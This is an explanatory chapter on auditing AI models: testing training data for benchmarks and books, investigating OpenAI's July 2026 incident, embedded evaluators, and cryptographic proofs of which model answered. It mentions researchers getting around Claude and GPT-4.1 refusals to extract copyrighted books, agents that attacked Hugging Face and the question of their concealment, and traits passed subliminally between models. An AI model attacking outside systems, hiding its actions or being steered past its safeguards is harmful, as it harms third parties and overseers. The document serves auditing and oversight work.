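Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data. The tests are still useful when researchers control the training data and can measure the errors, but with a closed model, a flag is at best a reason to investigate further.

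### Shuffled benchmarks

Some tests avoid the problem by using randomness that the auditor understands. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a developer trained a model on a benchmark, using the order of its questions. If the benchmark's creators put the questions in random order, a model that never encountered the file should find that order no more likely than any other. The auditor calculates the log probability of the whole file in its published order and in m shuffled orders. If b of the shuffled orders are more likely than the published one, the p-value is

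p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

A very small p-value would require a huge number of shuffles, so a second version of the test splits the file into 50 groups of questions. In each group, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. It then tests whether the average difference across the groups is above zero.

The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times in the data and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies of a benchmark. When the researchers tested four public models on eight benchmarks, Mistral 7B's p-value of 0.001 on a science benchmark stood out. Chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in about 3% of audits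 with 30 tests, so they treated the result as borderline.

The test can't detect a benchmark that the developer shuffled or reworded before training. It can also raise false alarms if the published order isn't random, for example because similar questions are grouped together.

### Planted strings

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a similar test that an author can prepare before publishing documents. The author generates many random strings, chooses one at random, and hides it in the documents, for example in the code of a web page. After the developer releases a model, the author ranks all the strings by the model's loss on them. If the published string has the lowest loss of 1,000 strings, the p-value is 0.001.

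Zhang and colleagues explain why this works without knowledge of the training data. In any model, only one of the 1,000 strings can rank first. If the developer never used the documents, the author's random choice had no effect on the model, so the chance that the author chose that string is at most 0.1%. More generally, the chance that the published string ranks among the top k of N is then at most k/N. In the earlier example, with a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result would raise a 10% suspicion to 97%.

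The guarantee holds only if the author chooses the string at random and it is meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The author should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of strings and the chosen one before running the test. Otherwise a sceptic could say that the author ran the test first and then picked the string that gave the best result.

A planted string has to appear often to leave a measurable effect. Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for random codes that already existed on a programming website, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times in its training data. A blogger with ten posts could not plant a string that often, though a newspaper easily could. A developer might also remove the string when cleaning its data. The method does not work for documents that are already online without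 such a string.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) adapts the idea to ordinary prose. A writer publishes one reworded version of each document, keeps others private, and tests whether the model assigns higher probability to the published ones. This avoids odd strings, but a developer could pick up the published wording from people who quote it.

All these tests require the log probability of a text that the auditor supplies, which few closed models now offer. Oren and colleagues call this black-box access, but it is grey-box by Casper and colleagues' definition. *DyePack* (2025) describes a test that appears better suited to closed models because it needs only the model's answers. The creators of a benchmark add some questions with a hidden trigger phrase and assign each a random target answer. With eight such questions and ten equally likely targets for each, a model that was not trained on the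 benchmark would match four or more targets only 0.5% of the time.

### Extracting memorized text

Auditors can also try to make a model reproduce a text. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this with 13 books on four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, while the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They measured success as

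share recovered = words in matching passages / words in the book

A passage counted only if it matched the book almost word for word, in the right order, for at least 100 words. These are the best results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage (words) | Approximate cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2 |
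| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. Harry Potter is an extreme case, and most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them still under copyright in the US. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training ended, and none could continue it.

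Long matches are strong evidence because they are very unlikely to occur by chance. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had two equally plausible options at each token, there would be about 10^15 possible versions, and an auditor who tried 10,000 prompts would have about a one in 100 billion chance of a false match. A summary of a book is much weaker evidence than a long quotation. Zhang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence that OpenAI had trained it on them, but the model could have learned enough from web pages about the books, such as Wikipedia articles.

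Failure to extract a text is not evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered other passages by starting again from later chapters. It also sometimes refused a request and later accepted the same one. Even without refusals, models memorize only part of their training data.

Even a successful extraction does not show where the developer got the text. Copies of a famous book appear all over the web, so an auditor can't tell from the result whether the developer used a purchased copy or a pirated one. The findings also cover only models from 2025, though the method still worked on some of them after a 90-day notice period.

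The methods differ in the access they need and in how well auditors can control false positives:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Is the false-positive rate known? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Usually log probabilities for the text | Not for a closed model |
| Shuffled benchmark | Log probabilities for the benchmark in many orders | Yes, if the original order was random |
| Planted string | Log probabilities, and a string published before training | Yes |
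| Planted answers | Ordinary answers, and a benchmark prepared in advance | Yes |
| Extraction | Ordinary answers, and a copy of the text | Not exactly, but tiny for long passages |

### What lawsuits have revealed

Courts can order a company to hand over internal records, which may answer questions that no test of the model could. In two US copyright cases decided in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors who sued brought no compelling evidence that the model could reproduce their books, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The court records still established that both companies had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

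The court in the Anthropic case found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions of printed books, and kept some pirated copies that it decided not to use for training. A test of the model could not have revealed any of this. The later $1.5 billion settlement included a list of nearly 500,000 works in which an author could look up a title, which isn't possible with a public summary. But the list covers books that Anthropic downloaded, so a book's presence on it does not prove that Anthropic trained a particular model on that book.

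In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the companies' public summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Auditors should therefore search court records as well, although these mostly concern older models and courts often seal parts of them.

### What unknown data does to an evaluation

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Suppose 20% of a benchmark leaked into the training data, and the model gets all of those questions right and 60% of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. It would rank above a model that scored 65% without having seen any of the questions, although it is worse at new ones. Contamination could also make a model look safer than it is, if the developer trained it to refuse the exact questions in a public safety test.

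An auditor who can't rule out contamination can write new questions, or reword old ones and see whether the score falls. Failing to detect a single copy of a benchmark in the training data may not matter much, since Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which one copy barely affected performance.

Training data can also affect a model's behaviour in ways that nobody could detect by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, compared with 12% before training. Harmful tendencies could pass from one model to another in the same way. The effect generally did not occur when the two models were built on different base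 models.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens that models with different preferences would have chosen differently. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect, so it is unclear how often it happens in commercial training, where developers mix data from many sources. Still, a developer can't show that AI-generated data is harmless just by filtering its visible content. An auditor should ask which model generated the data and whether it shares a base with the model under audit. The EU form answers part of this, because developers have to name any models on the market that they used to generate training data.

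### When several models answer under one name

Suppose the invented assistant reproduces three pages of a novel. A, B or C could have generated the text, or the assistant could have found it through a web search, in which case the novel might not be in any model's training data. The auditor should turn off web search if possible, then try the same extraction on A's own endpoint and on a downloaded copy of B.

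If B reproduces the pages, its training data almost certainly contained them. But A or C may have memorized them too, and either could have written the assistant's answer. If neither A nor B reproduces them, it becomes more likely that C wrote the answer, but the auditor can't be sure, because a model can fail to reproduce text it was trained on. For example, the assistant's hidden instructions might have made A more likely to continue the text than it was at its own endpoint.

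A planted string has the same limitation. If the assistant returned log probabilities, the router treated the published string like the others, and that string ranked first among 1,000, the result would be good evidence that at least one model's developer had used the documents, but it wouldn't show which one. The test would also be much less likely to succeed. If only C's training data contained the string and the router sent a random 2% of requests to C, the request with the published string would go to A or B 98% of the time.

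## Investigating models that outsiders cannot query

If an auditor suspects that model C wrote a harmful answer, only the company can put the question to C again, so the audit depends on what the company lets the auditor see. The same applies to models that their developers never release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers study such models through records, interviews and on-site work, and the companies' terms largely determined what the researchers could conclude.

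### Evidence other than the model's answers

Logs are the closest substitute for queries. They record what a model received and wrote, and sometimes its reasoning. With the router's log, an auditor of the invented assistant could pick out C's answers instead of sending thousands of random requests to reach them. But logs cover only situations that arose, and the auditor must trust whoever selected them.

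Staff can explain how a log was made and what it leaves out, but publishing what they say is harder. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, began a project inside OpenAI in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

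A company's internal test results cover more than an outsider could test. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. An auditor can check such scores by rerunning a random selection of the benchmarks. If 21 of the 212 scores were wrong, rerunning 20 benchmarks would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one.

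Auditors can also work on the company's premises under supervision. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor internal AI agents. Such work tests the controls around a model rather than the model itself.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype" that it had not intended to release. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the study.

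Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

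For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way probably makes the agents look more involved than they typically were. OpenAI did not supply a much fuller set until the third visit, when the total rose to about 1,300. Because of this delay, the investigators learned only on the last visit that a recurring label they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name.

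In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators could not query OpenAI's internal model or search the company's systems themselves. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data. They estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work.

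### What the terms supported and excluded

The transcripts were good evidence of what the agents did and wrote during the agreed period. To check how complete they were, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the source of each. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 allows only a rough estimate. If they had traced 92 messages, for example, the true share could have been from about 85% to 96%. The investigators also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although all those they found were small and easy to spot.

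Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of one million tokens takes about 50 hours to read, and many were longer. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model wrote over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The passages they checked by hand deserve more trust than counts that depend on the model's classifications.

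The agreement excluded three questions about the behaviour that METR had wanted investigations of this kind to cover:

- whether it was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how it arose in training, and how to address it

Answering the second question requires experiments with the model, such as repeating a task with different instructions. For the third, METR suggested more access in a proposal published the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder, investigators would search the training data for similar incidents and, in the most thorough studies, remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes.

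The agreement also excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The findings are therefore not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Objections and OpenAI's explanation

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders, but object that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accept that there may be legitimate reasons for a narrow scope, but not that the company under investigation should set it. They also criticize the small team, the short time and the use of a model that had taken part in the incident. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, agreed publicly that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer access.

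OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support this. The date is a reasonable limit for studying that attack, but not the whole incident, because OpenAI itself has described related activity before and after the period. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That explains why the investigators could not run experiments, but the questions that required experiments remain unanswered.

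The investigators included over 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in a private report. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 to be published, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also invited them back twice and greatly increased their usage limits at their request. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". It stands by its conclusions, but admits that while drafting and negotiating redactions it kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

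Jackson and Ford do not dispute any particular finding. Their objections matter most for the questions that the investigators could not ask.

### An assessment with most of its best evidence withheld

METR had far more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

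METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its published analysis of one benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

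METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and a table lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same access might therefore have reached a different figure.

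The access revealed information that the public could not have known. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

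### How to weigh a conclusion without its evidence

When a company withholds the evidence, readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement. The more often the auditor would reach a conclusion when it is false, the less that conclusion should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an internal model has a serious problem, and the auditor clears 90% of models without one but also wrongly clears 20% of models with one. If the auditor clears this model, the chance that it has a problem falls to 18%. But if the company chose which logs the auditor saw so that the auditor would miss 60% of problems, the chance falls only to 40%. Published evidence helps readers judge which case they are in, but redaction can remove the details they need to do so.

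Even without the evidence Anthropic withheld, readers have METR's benchmark analysis, which makes some acceleration likely but leaves a wide range for how much. The withheld evidence matters most for METR's choice of "about twice" within that range and for its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can also consider who benefits from the conclusion. METR's finding went further than Anthropic's public risk report, so it does not look like a favour to the company. This is only weak reassurance, because evidence of rapid progress can also appeal to customers and investors.

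Cotra (2026) gives a more general reason for caution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors use settled methods to check standardized claims, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies do not make claims about this that an auditor could verify. Cotra argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on "opaque judgment", because other experts need to see the evidence to find out which methods work.

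### What a redaction statement should contain

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It counted five redactions, marked each in a footnote and assessed the stated reasons. It found four of the redactions appropriately labelled and suggested a more accurate label for the fifth.

Even a complete count of redactions can miss evidence that the company never included in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on in an Anthropic report from February, although the report relied heavily on non-public tests and an internal survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

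Suppose auditors spent two weeks on site with C's logs. A useful statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Company's rights | The company could remove confidential information but could not change the findings. |
| What it removed | Four passages, each marked in the text: three about the router and one about a way around a safety check. |
| Reasons | Trade secrets for the first three and public safety for the fourth. The auditors think that one of the router passages contains no trade secret. |
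| Effect on the findings | C's failure rate of 10% does not depend on the removed passages. The explanation of why C fails does. |
| Likely effect on a reader | Someone who saw the passages would be more confident in the explanation and no less worried about C. |
| Left out without a mark | Two staff interviews that the company declined to confirm. |
| Who has seen the full text | The auditors and the company. No regulator has seen it. |

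The two rows about effects are the most important, because whether a conclusion holds can depend on one missing number, while a long redaction may be harmless.

### Auditors who work inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun placing outside evaluators inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets a goal of giving evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

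OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits, whereas the investigators of the July incident could do so only within seven fixed questions.

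OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September 2026.

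### Laws and commitments that provide access

All the access described so far depended on a company's consent. Four other routes exist or are on the way, and they differ in whether they reach models that a company uses only internally:

| Route | Status in December 2026 | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission evaluations | In force, with fines for refusing access | Generally not covered |
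| External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice | Voluntary for companies that sign | Generally not covered |
| Annual audits under Illinois SB 315 | Start in 2028 | Probably covered if the developer's safety framework includes them |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Promised by 31 December 2026 | No guarantee |

**European Commission evaluations.** Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a recital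 also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Commission probably could not evaluate the prototype in the OpenAI incident. If the invented assistant were sold in the EU and C were a general-purpose model, the Commission could probably evaluate C, because the company uses it to answer customers.

Companies can sign the EU Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to run their own tests and to have qualified outsiders test the models too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, or if they search early and can't find qualified evaluators. Signatories also have to assess a model's risks during development but, like the Act, the Code generally doesn't cover a model that the company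 never plans to release.

Illinois SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, which requires a developer's published safety framework to address catastrophic risks from using its models internally. An audit against such a framework would also cover internal models, but the developer writes the framework and so has considerable influence over what the auditor checks.

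Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, in a White House accord, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which does not oblige a company to open any particular model. OpenAI's first assessments do cover models during training and internal use, but the company could legally narrow that scope in the next round.

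### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. METR is funded by donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It doesn't need fees from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still needs them to grant it access again. Free computing credits are a smaller concern if the auditor discloses them and could work without them.

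Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Possible future deals between the two also affect independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. That work may be valuable for safety, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit.

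In the voluntary arrangements, the company chooses the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one even if every candidate is honest. The Commission can avoid this by appointing experts itself, and a regulator elsewhere could do the same by assigning auditors from an approved list.

Control over publication varies more than the word "independent" suggests:

| Work | What the company could do | What protected readers |
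|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Redact its own information, or leave without any announcement | No company could veto the report as a whole |
| METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version and disclosed the edits |
| The OpenAI incident investigation, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | The investigators could describe the scope and terms |
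| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR could disclose whether its findings depended on it |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information | OpenAI can't ask for this only because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed that participating companies had the right to withdraw quietly. This right can distort the picture of a whole industry. Suppose auditors examine 20 companies, ten of which have a serious problem, and are right about nine in each group. They draft ten favourable reports and ten unfavourable ones. If every company with an unfavourable draft withdraws, the public sees only the ten favourable reports. Nine of those are correct, but half of the companies examined have a serious problem. Auditors can prevent this distortion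 by publishing the list of participants before the work begins, so that a missing report is visible.

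## Proving which model ran

An evaluator who has studied a model inside a company still doesn't know whether customers get the same one. The company could show that they do, without publishing the weights. It would commit publicly to one exact set of weights, then include with each answer evidence that those weights produced it.

### Committing to a set of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model's file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that produces the same one. If a company publishes the hash of a model's weights, it can't later pass off other weights as the ones it hashed, and outsiders can't work out the weights from the hash.

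A hash identifies a model's exact weights. If the company updates A or stores it at lower precision, the hash changes, so every deployed version needs its own commitment. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as B and recompute its hash. Nobody outside the company can do this for A or C, so the company could publish the hash of a small, cheap model and call it A. The commitment becomes useful once someone independent has examined the weights behind it. If an evaluator records the hash in its report, customers can later check that the service still runs the model the evaluator tested.

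The user also needs a trustworthy place to look up the hash. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving a model's answers, requires a public registry, because a server operator who supplied the reference values could choose whichever ones suited them. The registry has to cover both the weights and the fixed settings used in the calculation.

A matching hash proves only the model's identity. A model that gives dangerous medical advice can still pass the check, and so can one that its developer trained on pirated books.

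### Hardware attestation step by step

One way to tie an answer to a commitment is attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software and weights it loaded. A typical design works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The server starts a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the memory there so that the server's operator can't read or change it.
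3. The processor hashes the program that it loads into this area. The result is called the measurement. The program contains the committed hash of the weights, and it stops if the weights it loads don't match.
4. The user sends a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the measurement, and a public key that belongs to the protected program.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the random number and the measurement, then encrypts the question so that only the protected program can read it.
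6. The program signs its answer.

The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old statement. Without the last step, a provider could attest one server that runs the claimed model and answer requests from another.

Cai and colleagues argue for attestation by protected hardware because a provider can shape the evidence that a statistical test relies on, for example by substituting only a few answers. With attestation, a provider who substituted 2% of the answers would have no valid signature for those answers, however closely they resembled the real model's. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the protected hardware slowed the service only modestly.

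Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, use attestation so that a device can check a server before sending it data. Apple also publishes its server software for researchers to inspect. The companies designed these services to protect users' data, not to give an auditor a record of which model produced each answer.

### What users of attestation have to trust

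Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip maker. Users depend on its root keys, its firmware, and its protection against side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing. They also need someone to read the measured program, because a processor will sign the measurement even if the program was written to deceive them.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat such protections by tampering with the connection between processor and memory. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limitation matters more in an audit than it may to a company worried about remote hackers, because the provider under suspicion may own the building where the servers stand. A provider that rents its servers would probably need the cloud company's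 help to tamper with them.

Attestation also needs suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation, whereas an outsider can run a statistical test on an endpoint without asking the provider.

### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider produces a file showing that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

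Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that XY = Z, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Working out XY in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

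X(Yr) = Zr

This test takes 75 million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses a finite field of q numbers, a wrong Z passes with probability at most 1/q.

Proof systems extend this idea so that the checker doesn't need the matrices either. The prover first commits to the numbers in the calculation and only then learns the random challenges, which both sides derive from a hash of those commitments. A prover who cheated would therefore need luck to pass the check. Sable draws its main challenges from a set of about 2^124 numbers, and Solberg puts the chance of cheating successfully at about 2^−103 for the whole proof.

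The calculation has to be exact, but ordinary serving has the rounding noise described earlier, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This is a slightly different model. On Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A company that served the original would often be unable to prove an honest answer using the whole-number version, so it would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone.

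### The size and speed of current proofs

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove which AI model produced an answer. Anthropic built it with university researchers and the cryptography company StarkWare. The largest model it has handled is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That is about 51 seconds per token, compared with about 9 milliseconds for FlashProve.

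| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time per token | 9 ms (24 requests at once) | 15 ms (four texts at once) to 30 ms |
| Cost compared with running the model | about 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
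| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but their overhead figures have different baselines. FlashProve's figure compares proving with a fast commercial-style setup on eight processors, while Sable's compares it with Solberg's own software for running the whole-number model.

FlashProve is also faster when it proves many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request. A batch takes nearly four minutes, so the proof arrives well after the answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests. A service that proved a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days.

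The figure of 111 tokens a second counts all the text that a proof processes, not just the part of the answer it certifies. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would pass as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, the sampling and the reason the reply ended.

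However, each Sable proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. This is a serious drawback for closed models, so for now Sable suits auditors of open-weight models like B. FlashProve hides the weights, so it could work for A.

Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve, and the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main guarantees. Pogorelec notes Anthropic's warning that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly. The FlashProve program that checks proofs needs the closest inspection, because a mistake there could let a false proof through. A mistake in the program that generates proofs can't get a false one past a correct checker, but it could leak the weights.

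A start-up called Attestable has announced its own proof system. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results from a single graphics processor. It also describes the system's window of about 16,000 tokens and its use of whole numbers in matrix multiplications as temporary limits.

### Proving only part of the work

Proving every answer would be far too expensive for most services at these prices, but an auditor can demand proofs for a random sample, provided the company doesn't know in advance which answers will be chosen. Suppose the invented company claimed that A wrote every answer, while C secretly wrote 2% of them. If an auditor chose 149 answers at random after users had received them and demanded a full proof of each, there would be a 95% chance that the company couldn't prove at least one. At 72 times the normal cost,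 proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the company's computing bill.

The prover can also sample within one answer. *FlashProve-Next*, which is Song's work and separate from Anthropic's project, records the calculation as the ordinary software runs it, then proves randomly chosen pieces. Each piece may differ from the exact result by a permitted rounding error, so the company doesn't have to serve a whole-number model. If half of the work is bad, ten samples would miss it about one time in 1,000. That isn't enough against a provider who can discard a failed proof and keep trying until the random choice is favourable, so Song uses 315 samples. Even then, the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the work. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples. The full proof has so far run only on small models, and took 450 seconds on one with 0.6 billion parameters.

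*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and opens only a few randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older full proof system, needed 388 seconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. A sampled proof can miss a small alteration in one answer, so it works best when a provider answers many requests and would face a heavy penalty if caught once.

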